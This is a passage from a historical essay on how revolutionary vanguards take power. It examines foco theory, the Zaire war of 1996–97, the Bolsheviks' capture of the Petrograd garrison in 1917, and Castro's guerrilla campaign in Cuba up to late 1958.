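The model of regime change that Baker and colleagues used can express the foco theory precisely. In the earlier example, a government with a strength of 0.6 survived because only 31 percent of people refused to defend it. Suppose that a guerrilla band survives for a year and everyone's impression of the government's strength drops by 0.2, although its actual strength has not changed. If people still use the cut-off of 0.5, refusal rises to 69 percent, which is more than the government's strength of 0.6, so the government falls.

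The band has created its own opening, but only within limits. Governments with a strength of up to 0.50 would fall without the band, and its presence raises that threshold to about 0.63. A government with a strength of 0.7 survives either way, because only half the people refuse to defend it. A government with a strength of 0.4 falls either way, though its conquerors may believe they brought it down. The example also assumes that people take the band's survival at face value. If they suspect that the army has merely neglected a remote mountain range, their impressions will change much less.

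On this reading, insurrection can create some of the missing conditions, as Guevara argued, but not all of them, as Lenin argued. Guevara's argument depends mostly on the "necessary minimum", and he never explained how to measure it in advance. *From Cuba to Bolivia* attributes the different results in the two countries to economic, social and nationalist pressures that helped the rebels in Cuba and were missing in Bolivia.

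### Planned revolutions

These writers were describing what Kamrava (2019), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, calls planned revolutions. The leaders start as a secretive group, form a party or guerrilla organisation, take up arms and recruit fighters. Kamrava places the October revolution and the revolutions in Cuba, China and Vietnam in this category.

China is probably the best evidence that organisation matters. Mao Zedong took about 1,000 followers into the mountains in 1927, and by 1930 the Red Army had at least 60,000 soldiers. Government offensives then drove the communists out of their southern base. About 100,000 people set out on the Long March in 1934, and only about one in ten reached the north. Most movements would not have survived such losses, but the communists rebuilt and took the country in 1949, showing the kind of continuity Lenin had in mind in 1902.

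Russia fits the category of planned revolutions less well. Its planned revolution came eight months after an unplanned one had removed the tsar, and Trotsky acknowledged that the Bolsheviks had won over most of the Petrograd garrison before the rising began. The Bolsheviks did plan their rising, but that does not show that their plan caused the state's weakness. Kamrava also writes that planned revolutions usually succeed against governments with narrow support and rotten institutions, so even this theory attributes much of their success to the state's own decay.

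### Winners with allies

The rival view is that the victors were large and had allies by the time they won. A vanguard usually enters the capital at the head of a coalition, and the vanguard's members later write the history. Castro's July 26 Movement included students, workers, peasants and fishermen, and Kamrava notes that most of its fighters in the mountains came from cities. Other groups were also fighting Batista. Kamrava considers the July 26 Movement the most determined of them, but warns that the "myth of the Sierra", the story of a war won in the mountains, has overshadowed what the urban groups contributed. Glaberman makes a similar point with figures from Jean-Paul Sartre, who said that about 19,000 of the regime's 20,000 victims were in the cities. The total came from the revolution's supporters and is probably far too high.

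A foreign patron can quickly give a rebel group what it would otherwise spend years obtaining from the population. A group with a strong enough patron may not need much popular support or even much of an organisation. This could explain why Stephan and Chenoweth found that violent campaigns with open foreign support were nearly three times as likely to succeed. But patrons have good reason to prefer groups that already look likely to win, so part of this link may reflect which groups they chose rather than the effect of their help.

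Governments have foreign backers too. A ruler whose army has stopped fighting can survive if an ally's troops arrive in time, so a small armed group may get its chance to seize power because that ally decided not to intervene.

### Zaire, 1996–1997

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how much an armed group can achieve with outside support. Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled the country since 1965. By the 1990s his government often failed to pay its soldiers, who rioted and looted in 1991 and 1993. After the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, more than a million Rwandans fled into eastern Zaire. They included soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the killings and who used the refugee camps as bases for attacks on Rwanda.

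In October 1996, with Rwandan and Ugandan backing, four small Zairean opposition groups formed an alliance. Laurent-Désiré Kabila became its spokesman and then its leader. Angola joined in early 1997 because Mobutu had long helped rebels against its government. In about seven months, the alliance advanced more than 1,500 kilometres from the eastern border to Kinshasa, the capital, which fell on 17 May 1997. Most of Mobutu's army fled rather than fight. That July, Paul Kagame, then Rwanda's defence minister, told the *Washington Post* that Rwanda had planned and directed the campaign and that its troops had taken part.

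Kabila had been a rebel since the 1960s. Guevara went to the Congo in 1965 to help the same rebellion, and Kruijt counts this among Guevara's three ill-fated campaigns. For three decades Kabila never seriously threatened Mobutu, but he won within months of gaining powerful patrons.

Mobutu was also weaker by 1997. He was ill with cancer, his army was in worse condition, and his foreign allies had lost interest after the Cold War. In 1977 France flew in Moroccan troops to help him against invading rebels, and in 1978 French and Belgian paratroopers intervened. No Western government sent troops to save him in 1997.

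The next war shows the patrons' role more clearly. Kabila fell out with Rwanda and Uganda in 1998, and they backed a new rebellion against him. Rwandan troops and their allies came close to Kinshasa within weeks. Angola and Zimbabwe then sent troops to defend the government, and the attack on the capital failed. The Congolese state was still very weak and the Rwandan army still formidable, but Angola, one of the main patrons of the earlier rebellion, had changed sides.

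Zaire is therefore a poor example of a vanguard making its own opening. The alliance was only months old and lacked the Bolsheviks' years of preparation. Its victory suggests that a long-established party is unnecessary when neighbouring armies do much of the fighting and the government's soldiers are unwilling to fight.

### Telling the explanations apart

The two views predict different things, and researchers can check some of them:

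| Evidence | If organisation decides | If allies and patrons decide |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups face the same weak government | The group that looked best organised beforehand wins | The group with the strongest backers wins, even if it is new |
| A group gains a patron | Its prospects improve slowly, as it trains and recruits | Its prospects improve at once |
| A patron leaves or changes sides | The group suffers but recovers | The group stalls or collapses |
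| Records show who fought the decisive battles | Mostly the group's own members | Mostly allied or foreign troops |

Zaire fits the right-hand column on nearly every row. The evidence from China is mixed. The communists recovered from the Long March through their own organisation, but Japan's invasion weakened their main enemy, and Stalin gave them advice and logistical support. Mao then ignored Stalin's wishes and pressed on with conquering the country, so helping a group does not always give a patron control over it.

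Coalitions are harder to classify, because winning allies is part of running a party well. If other groups joined while the vanguard was still losing, its leaders probably persuaded them, but groups that joined in the last few weeks may only have been backing the likely winner.

None of these comparisons can establish whether the vanguard weakened the state in the first place. That requires dated records of pay, desertion and disobeyed orders from before the rebels became a serious threat, and the same records from similar governments that faced no rebels. Guevara's claim would be less plausible if armies without an armed opponent fell apart just as quickly. If those armies held together, the structural view would need to be revised to give rebels a larger role.

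## Petrograd, 1917: a party takes a capital whose army will not fight

The soldiers stationed in Petrograd helped to bring down the tsar in February 1917. In October they declined to defend the government that had replaced him. The Bolsheviks had little to do with the tsar's fall, but they spent the months after it competing for the soldiers' support. Historians still disagree about whether the party was a minority that grabbed the state or the leader of a popular majority. The answer depends on whom they count, and on what those people thought they were supporting. (Russia still used the Julian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one, and historians usually keep its dates for 1917.)

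### The garrison changes sides

In 1905 the Petrograd garrison stayed loyal and saved the monarchy, but by 1917 it was a very different force. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch writes in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* that the elite guards regiments lost most of their trained men in the campaigns of 1914–1916. Poorly trained wartime recruits and men who had recovered after evacuation from the front replaced them. Between 215,000 and 300,000 soldiers were in or near the city. Most of the infantry belonged to reserve units that trained replacements for the front, so they could expect to go there themselves.

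Strikes and protests over bread began on 23 February. According to New Politics, 400,000 workers were soon on strike, and Cossacks and soldiers refused to fire on the crowds. Some units did fire on 26 February, but the next day one regiment after another mutinied. The city's 3,500 police went into hiding. The fighting left roughly 1,400 people dead or wounded, and the tsar abdicated on 2 March.

The Bolsheviks had at most about 24,000 members in the whole empire at the time, and most of their leaders were in prison, in Siberia or abroad. Lenin was in Switzerland, where he had said in January that his generation might not live to see the revolution.

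### Two sets of orders

Two bodies then claimed authority in Petrograd. Politicians from the old parliament, the Duma, formed the Provisional Government. Workers and soldiers elected the Petrograd Soviet, whose early leaders were mostly Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries.

On 1 March, in *Order No. 1* (1917), the Petrograd Soviet told every unit in the district to elect a committee from the lower ranks, which would control all weapons and never hand them over to officers. Soldiers were to answer to the Soviet in politics and to carry out the Duma military commission's orders only if these did not conflict with the Soviet's. The Soviet still demanded strict discipline on duty, but it abolished compulsory saluting off duty and forbade officers to address soldiers as "thou". It also pressed the government into promising that units that had joined the revolution could keep their weapons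 and stay in Petrograd.

In April a few regiments joined street protests against the government's foreign policy. General Kornilov, who then commanded the Petrograd district, ordered them back to barracks, but they ignored him. They stopped protesting when the Soviet's executive committee told them to.

By the usual test of whether soldiers obey, the state had therefore collapsed in the capital about six months before the Bolsheviks took power. The government survived because the Soviet's moderate leaders supported it on most major questions and used their authority over the troops on its behalf. Its survival depended on their keeping control of the Soviet.

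The Bolsheviks worked harder than anyone else to exploit this weakness, though they had not created it. Rabinowitch finds that every major party eventually set up a military branch, but only the Bolshevik Military Organization was really active in the garrison. By mid-May it had more than 1,000 members in Petrograd. Its newspaper for soldiers, *Soldatskaia pravda*, had a circulation of 50,000, half of it in the garrison and the rest at the front. But moderates still controlled the committees in most regiments.

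### A failed offensive and a failed rising

Alexander Kerensky, a moderate socialist who became war minister in May, launched an offensive against Austria-Hungary and Germany on 18 June. Military leaders hoped a victory would restore discipline. After some early gains the attack failed, and in July the Germans broke through the Russian lines. The Russian Reader's *Why the Bolsheviks Won* says the defeat strengthened antiwar feeling in the army.

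The offensive had already caused trouble in Petrograd, because the front needed men and guns from the garrison. On 3 July, new orders to send them set off a revolt in the First Machine Gun Regiment. Other radical units, factory workers and sailors from the nearby Kronstadt naval base joined in, demanding that the Soviet take power. These demonstrations became known as the July Days.

The Russian Reader calls the rising spontaneous, but Rabinowitch finds that members of the Bolshevik Military Organization helped to plan it. The organization's leaders had begun preparing a rising on about 22 June, partly because they feared losing their followers to the anarchists. Lenin thought it was too early and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the party's Central Committee agreed to lead the movement only after it was under way.

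At the height of the rising, hardly any of the garrison would help the government. But four of the guards regiments that had rebelled first in February ignored the Bolsheviks' appeals, and several other units gave up after a few hours. Then news reached the city that loyal troops were coming from the front. The government also released documents that supposedly showed Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral now came to the government's aid, and the rising collapsed.

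Lenin blamed the July defeat mainly on conditions outside the party, and the garrison's behaviour largely supports his explanation. In both July and October the government had few active defenders at first. In July it could still win over neutral regiments and bring in reliable troops from outside, but by October it could do neither.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the Bolsheviks changed too. In July the demonstrators wanted the Soviet to take power, but its leaders refused, and the Bolsheviks had no agreed plan for what to do next. Better leadership in October may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain why regiments that had opposed the Bolsheviks in July sided with the Soviet three months later.

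The government made little use of its victory. Kerensky, now prime minister, approved a plan to remove 100,000 unreliable soldiers from the garrison, but officials carried it out only in part, and commanders at the front did not want the men. The authorities arrested many Bolsheviks but tried none of them, and Lenin escaped to Finland.

Even so, the party probably could not have taken the city that summer. Trotsky writes that the moderates still dominated the garrison throughout August, and that the Red Guard, the workers' militia, had only a few thousand rifles left. In his view, a rising then might have ended in a cruel defeat.

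### Kornilov's revolt

Kornilov became commander-in-chief in July. In late August he sent troops towards Petrograd to impose military rule. Historians disagree about how far Kerensky had encouraged him before turning against him. Socialist parties, railway workers and soldiers joined forces to stop the advance, which failed within days without a shot being fired.

Kornilov's revolt split the state's leaders and discredited both sides with the garrison. Soldiers knew that Kerensky and Kornilov had discussed restoring the death penalty and curbing the soldiers' committees, so many concluded that the two men had conspired against them. Officers lost what authority they still had. To defend itself, the government had to release imprisoned Bolsheviks and allow their supporters to take up arms. The revolt also seemed to confirm the Bolsheviks' months of warnings about a counterrevolution.

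Historians still dispute Kornilov's aims. Leonard Schapiro saw him as a soldier who wanted to restore order. In a 1977 letter to The New York Review of Books, Rabinowitch replied that Kornilov had demanded drastic military control of the railways and factories, and had chosen a notorious reactionary to lead the march on the capital. The effect on the garrison depended more on what the soldiers believed about his intentions than on the intentions themselves.

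Kornilov's failure also suggests that not just anyone could have taken power in 1917. Even as commander-in-chief, he could not get his troops to Petrograd and make them fight. The government was weak against opponents whom the soldiers and railway workers would tolerate, but they would not tolerate Kornilov.

In September the Bolsheviks won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, and Trotsky became chairman of the Petrograd soviet. A party that wanted to remove the government now controlled the body that the garrison obeyed. The moderates had lost the authority they had used to support Kerensky.

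### The contest for the garrison

The Bolsheviks were far from ready to use this advantage. In September, Lenin wrote from Finland demanding an immediate rising, and by one member's later account, the Central Committee voted unanimously to burn his letters. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum recounts in *Bolsheviks Seize Power* that on 10 October, with Lenin back in Petrograd, the committee voted ten to two to put an armed rising on the agenda. The resolution set no date.

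Five days later, nineteen representatives of the party's local districts described the mood in their areas. Eight thought people were ready to act, six found the mood unclear, and five said people did not want to come out. A leader of the Military Organization called the decision to rise premature. At another meeting the next day, one of the party's best speakers said crowds had met his appeals with bewilderment.

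A district organiser said that month that the masses would come out if the Soviet called them, but that few would do so for the party. This difference explains much of what followed. Rabinowitch similarly concludes that only a fairly small share of the soldiers were politically active, and that most wanted to avoid the front, distrusted Kerensky and regarded the soviets as the legitimate heirs of the February revolution.

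Kerensky then gave the Bolsheviks their cause. On 5 October he told the district commander to prepare troops for transfer to the front, citing a German threat to Petrograd. Russian commanders do not seem to have expected an early attack, and Rabinowitch thinks Kerensky mainly wanted to get rid of the unruly regiments. Almost the whole garrison declared no confidence in the government, including most of the major units that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July. Some Cossack units said they would stay neutral.

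Mark Broido, a Menshevik, proposed that the Soviet form a committee to plan the city's defence. This became the Military Revolutionary Committee, through which the Bolsheviks took power. Its roughly 66 members included anarchists and Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a radical group that was breaking away from the Socialist Revolutionary Party. A young Left Socialist Revolutionary chaired the committee, but Trotsky and the leaders of the Bolshevik Military Organization effectively ran it.

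On 21 October the committee demanded the right to approve all orders to the garrison. The district commander refused, and nearly every unit then agreed to ignore orders that the committee had not approved. This deprived the government of its main defence before the Bolsheviks had taken any buildings, and Trotsky later judged that it had settled at least three-quarters of the outcome.

The soldiers had put the Soviet's orders above the government's since the spring. Until September the Soviet had rarely overruled it, but now the Soviet's leaders intended to overthrow the government.

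### 24–26 October

Early on 24 October, Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers. The Military Revolutionary Committee treated this as an attack on the revolution and sent troops to reopen them. Over the next day, soldiers, sailors and Red Guards occupied bridges, railway stations and public buildings, usually without resistance. Kerensky left the city to look for loyal troops.

Most of the other ministers waited in the Winter Palace. Officer cadets, some Cossacks and part of a women's battalion defended it, but many left during the day. The cruiser *Aurora* fired blanks. In the early hours of 26 October the attackers entered the palace and arrested the ministers.

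Meanwhile, the Second Congress of Soviets, with delegates from across Russia, had opened elsewhere in the city. Most of the Mensheviks and the moderate Socialist Revolutionaries walked out in protest at the rising. The remaining delegates approved the transfer of power to the soviets and then an all-Bolshevik government.

Contemporaries and historians give widely varying figures for the forces involved, and some are little more than guesses:

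| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bolshevik members, February | 10,000–24,000 | The high figure is the usual Soviet one |
| Bolshevik members, October | 200,000–400,000 | The high figure is a party organiser's claim at the time |
| Garrison, February | 215,000–300,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Garrison, autumn | About 150,000 | Rabinowitch |
| Red Guards in Petrograd, October | 20,000–30,000 | Common estimates |
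| Active participants in the seizure | 25,000–30,000 at most | Trotsky's later estimate |
| Defenders of the government | 1,500–3,000 | Common estimates, before most of them left |
| Deaths in the capture of Petrograd | A handful | Most accounts |

If Trotsky's estimate is right, about one in twenty of the city's soldiers and workers took an active part. The attackers still outnumbered the defenders by roughly ten to one, but if the whole garrison had fought for the government, it would have outnumbered the attackers by about five to one. The Bolsheviks' strength therefore depended almost entirely on what the soldiers in the barracks chose to do.

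Rabinowitch thinks even a few disciplined units might have defeated the uprising. In his 1977 letter, he also argued that earlier historians had greatly exaggerated the strength and role of the Red Guard. On that view, the party's own armed force mattered less to its success than the garrison's refusal to fight.

### What the Constituent Assembly vote measured

Voting for the Constituent Assembly, which was to decide how Russia should be governed, began on 12 November, less than three weeks after the rising. Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* puts the Bolshevik share at 24 percent of about 42 million votes. The Socialist Revolutionary factions together received about half.

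The Bolsheviks did much better in the cities. They won about half the vote in Moscow and 45 percent in Petrograd, where the Socialist Revolutionaries won only 16 percent. Among soldiers voting in Petrograd, the Bolsheviks won 77 percent.

Their support at the front varied just as widely. Lenin (1919) published figures that give the following shares:

| Front | Bolsheviks | Socialist Revolutionaries |
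|---|---|---|
| Western | 67% | 19% |
| Northern | 62% | 31% |
| South-Western | 30% | 40% |
| Romanian | 15% | 60% |
| Caucasian | 14% | 86% |

A later count puts the Northern Front closer to 56 percent, but the pattern is the same. The Northern and Western fronts were closest to Petrograd and Moscow. A study quoted by Cliff, a Marxist biographer of Lenin, found that the Socialist Revolutionaries did better the farther soldiers were from the cities and from Bolshevik organisers.

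Lenin used these results to explain how a party with a quarter of the vote had won. He argued that it had a "striking force", meaning overwhelming strength at the decisive place and time. He also claimed that half the armed forces were Bolshevik, although his own totals give only about 40 percent. But his main point holds, because soldiers on the Romanian Front who opposed the rising could do little about it, while those near Petrograd could have stopped it.

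The vote is an imperfect guide to opinion on 25 October. By the time people voted, the Bolsheviks had called for peace and authorised peasants to take private land. In *Democratic Support for the Bolshevik Revolution*, Markevich and Castaneda Dower (2020) compared results from more than 450 districts and found that the Bolsheviks did better where there were more industrial workers, more private land to redistribute or a garrison. They interpret this partly as a reward for the new decrees, so some of the party's votes may have come from people it won over after taking power.

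They also report that historians regard the election as reasonably free and fair. Soldiers and other groups put pressure on voters in some places, but probably not enough to change the result.

The Socialist Revolutionary vote is also hard to interpret, because the party had drawn up its lists of candidates before its left wing formally broke away. People who supported the October rising and people who opposed it often voted for the same list. Lenin used this to argue that the result was undemocratic. He had a point about the lists, but new elections could have fixed that. Instead, the Bolsheviks let the assembly meet once, on 5 January 1918, and sent Red Guards to keep the delegates out the next day.

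The Bolsheviks therefore had a large majority among the soldiers in the capital and the largest share of the vote in both main cities, but only a minority in the country as a whole. Their voters did not necessarily want one-party rule, since the party had campaigned for a government of the soviets.

### Coup or revolution

Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), considered February a genuine revolution and October a classic coup d'état. In his account, a small party led by a man determined to rule took over the government behind a show of mass participation. The Bolsheviks themselves called the October takeover the "October Coup" until the early 1920s, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, though the Russian word, *perevorot*, can also mean an upheaval more generally.

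Rabinowitch and other social historians studied factories, barracks and local party committees, and saw a broad popular movement. They argue that the Bolsheviks won because they promised peace and a socialist government based on the soviets, which many workers and soldiers wanted. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch points out that Soviet historians also credited a disciplined party under Lenin's brilliant leadership, although they thought it was carrying out the people's will. Many of their Western opponents agreed with them about the party's discipline but not about its popularity.

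Rabinowitch describes the Bolsheviks as a relatively open and decentralised party whose local leaders often ignored Lenin or adapted his instructions. If they had followed his orders in September, they might have suffered another defeat like the one in July. The party therefore succeeded partly because members who knew the mood of the barracks refused to act too soon. This is almost the reverse of the common idea that a vanguard wins because its members do what they are told.

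Pipes's reading explains the timing and the result better. Lenin insisted on acting before the Congress of Soviets met, although the congress was likely to support soviet power anyway. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), Rabinowitch reports that about 505 of 670 delegates arrived in favour of soviet power, while only about 300 were Bolsheviks. A peaceful transfer would probably have produced a coalition of socialist parties. Acting first helped Lenin avoid one, because the moderates walked out of the congress in protest. Pipes's account also fits the small number of active participants and the later closure of the Constituent Assembly.

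Rabinowitch's reading explains the government's fall better. A conspiracy can explain how a building was captured, but not why about 150,000 soldiers let it happen, why the July rising failed, why Kornilov's troops did not reach the capital, or why the garrison obeyed the Soviet's committee in October. All of these outcomes depended on what large numbers of people would accept.

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Rabinowitch wrote that the government's fate was settled before 24 October, but the composition of the new regime was not. Schapiro, who stressed Lenin's manoeuvres, replied that Lenin's genius lay in using mass support for popular government to create a party government. The evidence from Petrograd suggests that most politically active soldiers and workers wanted the soviets to rule, and that a minority decided which party would rule in their name.

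### Holding the capital and winning the country

Control of Petrograd did not give the Bolsheviks control of Russia. In *History of the Russian Revolution to Brest-Litovsk*, Trotsky recalls that the new government was cut off from the provinces. Senior railway, postal and telegraph officials opposed it, and town councils and army committees sent telegrams threatening to sweep the rebels away.

The first attempts to reverse the seizure were small. On 29 October about 830 officer cadets and their allies revolted in Petrograd and lost, in fighting that killed far more people than the capture of the Winter Palace. A small force of Cossacks advanced on the city for Kerensky but failed to take it. In Moscow the fighting lasted until 2 November and killed several hundred people. Kerensky's difficulty in finding troops suggests that the army had collapsed well beyond the capital.

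The garrison that would not fight for Kerensky was not much use to the Bolsheviks either. Rabinowitch notes that sailors and Red Guards proved more reliable in combat. In 1918 the Bolsheviks had to build a new army, which they did by conscripting peasants and employing thousands of former tsarist officers. By 1920 the Red Army had about five million men on paper.

The Bolsheviks needed far more force to keep power than to seize it. They took Petrograd in October 1917 with a small armed force and little bloodshed because hardly anyone opposed them. In the civil war, they defeated several armed opponents, some of whom had foreign help, by governing territory, raising troops and using terror. Millions of people died during the war, mostly from hunger and disease.

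Lenin made a similar distinction in 1919, writing that the party's strength in the cities and the army could have given it only a brief and unstable victory if it had not then won over the peasants. He argued that a party should take power first and then use the state to gain a majority, for example by giving peasants land. The civil war shows that this could work, but not that the peasants had agreed to Bolshevik rule. Many resisted it, especially when the government seized their grain.

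The assembly's supporters fared worse. According to Siegelbaum, the Socialist Revolutionaries who tried to set up a rival government on the Volga attracted little popular support, and the conservative admiral Alexander Kolchak overthrew what was left of it in November 1918. The party had won the most votes in the country, but it could not raise an army from its voters. Many of them had mainly wanted land, which the Bolsheviks had already let them take.

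### Russia on the five features

Russia was fighting a major war that the Bolsheviks had not caused. The war had destroyed the old guards regiments, filled the capital with reluctant recruits and made every order to send troops to the front a political crisis. The Provisional Government was partly responsible for its own weakness, because it could have eased much of this pressure by leaving the war but chose to keep fighting.

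The elite split twice. The generals abandoned the tsar in February, and in August Kerensky, the prime minister, and Kornilov, the commander-in-chief, turned on each other. The Bolsheviks caused neither split, although fear of them helped bring about Kornilov's revolt.

The state of the army is the strongest evidence for the structural view, because soldiers had stopped reliably obeying the government by April, when Bolshevik influence was still limited. But the July Days show that the collapse was incomplete, and the Bolsheviks helped deepen it over the following months. They were also the only major party that seriously tried to win over the garrison. The war and the February revolution seem to have broken the government's hold over its soldiers, while Bolshevik efforts seem to have done much to determine whom the soldiers obeyed instead.

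Germany was at most a partial patron. It let Lenin cross its territory on his way home in April, and German records show payments meant for Russian revolutionaries. Historians disagree about how much of the money reached the Bolsheviks and what difference it made. No German troops fought beside them in Petrograd. The German army helped them mainly by defeating Russia's, which it would have tried to do anyway.

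The party began the year with no more than about 24,000 members and had at least 200,000 by October. Even 200,000 is too many for a conspiratorial band, though it was only a little over one in a thousand of the empire's people. The party grew over about eight months, and for most of that time it could publish newspapers, hold meetings and stand in elections. Few armed vanguards have had that much freedom to recruit under the government they meant to overthrow.

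## Cuba, 1956–1959: how a few hundred guerrillas outlasted an army

Unlike the Petrograd garrison, which had stopped obeying the government months before the Bolsheviks moved against it, Cuba's army fought Fidel Castro's guerrillas for more than a year and a half before it gave up. Fulgencio Batista, the dictator it served, had first come to power through a sergeants' revolt in 1933, which removed the old officer corps, as Verso Books' *Prologue to the Cuban Revolution pt III* recounts. He took power again in a coup in March 1952, shortly before a presidential election he was likely to lose. His army had American weapons and greatly outnumbered the rebels throughout the war. Historians disagree about whether the guerrillas defeated the army, whether a movement in the cities was mainly responsible, or whether the army had already decayed from within.

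### The landing and the survivors

Castro was a young lawyer who had planned to run for Congress in the election Batista prevented. On 26 July 1953 he led about 160 rebels against the Moncada barracks in Santiago, the main city of the eastern province of Oriente. According to Julia Sweig's *Inside the Cuban Revolution* (2002), a study based on the movement's archives, soldiers captured, tortured and murdered nearly half the rebels. Batista released Castro in an amnesty in 1955. Castro then went to Mexico to prepare an invasion, and named his organisation the 26th of July Movement after the failed attack.

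On 2 December 1956 the yacht *Granma* landed 82 men, including Castro, on the coast of Oriente. Frank País, the movement's organiser in Santiago, had staged a rising two days earlier to tie down the army, but it produced only a few work stoppages and acts of sabotage. Within days the army had killed, captured or scattered most of the landing party. In the official story there were twelve survivors, which echoes the number of apostles. In other accounts, about twenty men regrouped in the nearby Sierra Maestra mountains. The count depends partly on the date, because stragglers kept arriving.

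In January 1957 about 22 rebels captured an army post held by 15 soldiers. The next month Castro gave an interview to *The New York Times*, disproving reports that he was dead. Leaders of the movement's urban underground came to the mountains at the same time. Some wanted Castro to go abroad and raise money, but they agreed instead to build up his force. País sent about fifty reinforcements that spring, which more than doubled the force's size. On 28 May between 80 and 127 rebels overran the garrison at El Uvero.

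Other armed groups had less luck. In March 1957 the Student Revolutionary Directorate and supporters of the president Batista had overthrown attacked the presidential palace, and more than forty people died. In May another expedition landed in northern Oriente from the *Corinthia*. Local peasants reported the landing to the army, which killed all but a few of the men. In September sailors mutinied at the port of Cienfuegos, and the government crushed the mutiny within about a day.

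The government had also defeated the Moncada attack and the Santiago rising, as well as a plot to seize a base near Havana in 1953 and an officers' conspiracy in 1956. In all, at least seven armed attempts had failed by the end of 1957, one of them led by Castro. A history that follows only the *Granma* survivors makes Batista's state look weaker than it was at the time.

### The strike and the summer offensive

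On 14 March 1958 the United States held back 1,950 rifles that Cuba had bought, and it soon stopped all shipments of combat arms. People usually call this an embargo, though in *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation*, Stewart (1958) told a journalist that the word was not strictly accurate. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Cuba*, Herter (1958) attributed the decision to Batista's failure to create the conditions for fair elections. Batista had just suspended constitutional guarantees again and ordered a 35 percent increase in the armed forces. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, Snow warned that the decision might hasten Batista's fall.

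The movement still expected to win in the cities through a general strike, with the guerrillas in support. It called the strike for 9 April, but few workers joined. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* called the strike a "dismal failure" and concluded that the rebels lacked the popular support they claimed.

That conclusion went too far. Sweig describes obstacles to the strike that had little to do with Batista's popularity. The official union confederation forbade strikes and had workers fired for opposing the government. The Communists had the best contacts among sugar workers, but many members of the 26th of July Movement were anti-communist and reluctant to work with them. Several historians have blamed Castro for forcing the strike on the underground, but Sweig finds that the underground initiated it. The strike's failure gave Castro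 control of the whole movement.

Batista saw the failed strike as his chance to finish the war and launched an offensive. Historians date its start anywhere from late May to late June. Castro later said that 10,000 soldiers attacked about 300 guerrillas, while other accounts put the number of soldiers at 12,000.

In July the rebels surrounded a battalion that had landed by sea near the La Plata river. Its commander, Major José Quevedo, surrendered with more than 400 men and later joined the rebels. At Las Mercedes, at the end of the month, the army did much better. General Eulogio Cantillo drew the guerrillas into a trap and killed about 70 of them. Castro proposed a ceasefire, Cantillo accepted, and the surviving rebels slipped back into the mountains while it lasted. (A common figure for rebel deaths in the entire offensive is 27, which cannot be right if 70 died in this battle.)

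The usual figures for the army's losses are 207 dead, 30 wounded and 433 captured. Together, these were about 6 percent of the attacking force and a smaller share of the whole army. An army that still wanted to win could have replaced those men and attacked again, but Batista's never mounted another offensive on that scale.

### Why the army stopped fighting

American officials asked the same question a few weeks after Batista fell. Wardlaw, in *Memorandum From the Chief of the Division of Research and Analysis*, judged that the army's lack of will to fight was the "primary cause" of Batista's downfall. That judgment rules out a simple military explanation but doesn't explain why the soldiers lost their will.

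The guerrillas outlasted the army partly because of how Batista chose his commanders. He rewarded the officers who had helped him take power in a coup. One of them, General Francisco Tabernilla, became the head of the armed forces, and several of Tabernilla's relatives held senior posts. One of these relatives, Alberto del Río Chaviano, had left the army as a captain in 1951, came back as a colonel after the coup, and later became a general. He commanded troops in Oriente during the war and then in Las Villas, the central province where the army finally gave way.

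Batista also removed officers he could not trust. *Deserción de las élites y fiscalidad rebelde* (López Acón, 2024), a study of Cuban, Spanish and British archives, describes how the purges that followed the 1956 conspiracy and the Cienfuegos mutiny weakened the army. The purges protected Batista from a coup but left him with a less capable officer corps and few people who could have replaced him. In November 1958 the intelligence chiefs of the US Army and Air Force could not name any Cuban officer capable of overthrowing him.

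The plots continued anyway. According to the CIA's *Developments in Cuba Since Mid-November* (1958), the government arrested many officers on 27 November, some for conspiracy and others for refusing to keep fighting. It retired one respected general it suspected of involvement. It suspected Cantillo too, but kept him in command of the Santiago district and watched him closely.

López Acón cites former Batista officials who said that between 30 and 60 percent of the troops were guarding estates, sugar mills and rice fields or doing other special duties, including working as generals' servants. If the army had 46,000 men, as *Time* magazine estimated, that left between 18,000 and 32,000 for everything else. Many of those were beginners. In November Cantillo reported that his new recruits had learned to shoot in five days, and about a quarter of the army had trained for only two months. Ordinary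 soldiers also had their own reasons to avoid combat. The Spanish ambassador reported a saying among them that they would not die for eighty pesos, their monthly pay.

Meanwhile, surrender was becoming safer. Over the summer, the rebels handed hundreds of prisoners to the Red Cross and made truces with local army commanders. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that fear keeps soldiers from defecting to armed rebels, and Castro's treatment of prisoners reduced that fear.

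The loss of American support probably hurt the army's morale more than its firepower. The army had received American equipment for years without beating the guerrillas, and *Telegram From the Embassy in the Dominican Republic* (Farland, 1958) reported that the Dominican Republic was still supplying it with small arms. But López Acón writes that senior officers became demoralised from the time the United States suspended arms shipments. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought many Cuban soldiers had concluded that if Washington was not helping Batista, it must be helping Castro. In mid-December the American ambassador told Batista's foreign minister that the United States would no longer support the government.

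The guerrillas seem to have exposed a weakness in Batista's army that they had not created. By 1956, when Castro had no fighters in Cuba, Batista had already promoted his friends and purged his critics. Yet the army crushed the Cienfuegos mutiny in 1957 and obeyed orders to attack the Sierra Maestra in 1958. It began to avoid combat on a large scale only after that attack failed. From then on, López Acón writes, it abandoned its outposts and gathered in its barracks. Without the guerrillas, Batista's bad commanders might have kept their posts for years.

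### The march west

In late August Che Guevara and Camilo Cienfuegos led two columns, about 230 men in total, out of the Sierra Maestra towards the centre of the island. The army could still win a fight in September, when it ambushed and broke up another column, led by Jaime Vega. Guevara and Cienfuegos reached the province of Las Villas in October. Guerrillas from the Student Directorate had been fighting there since February.

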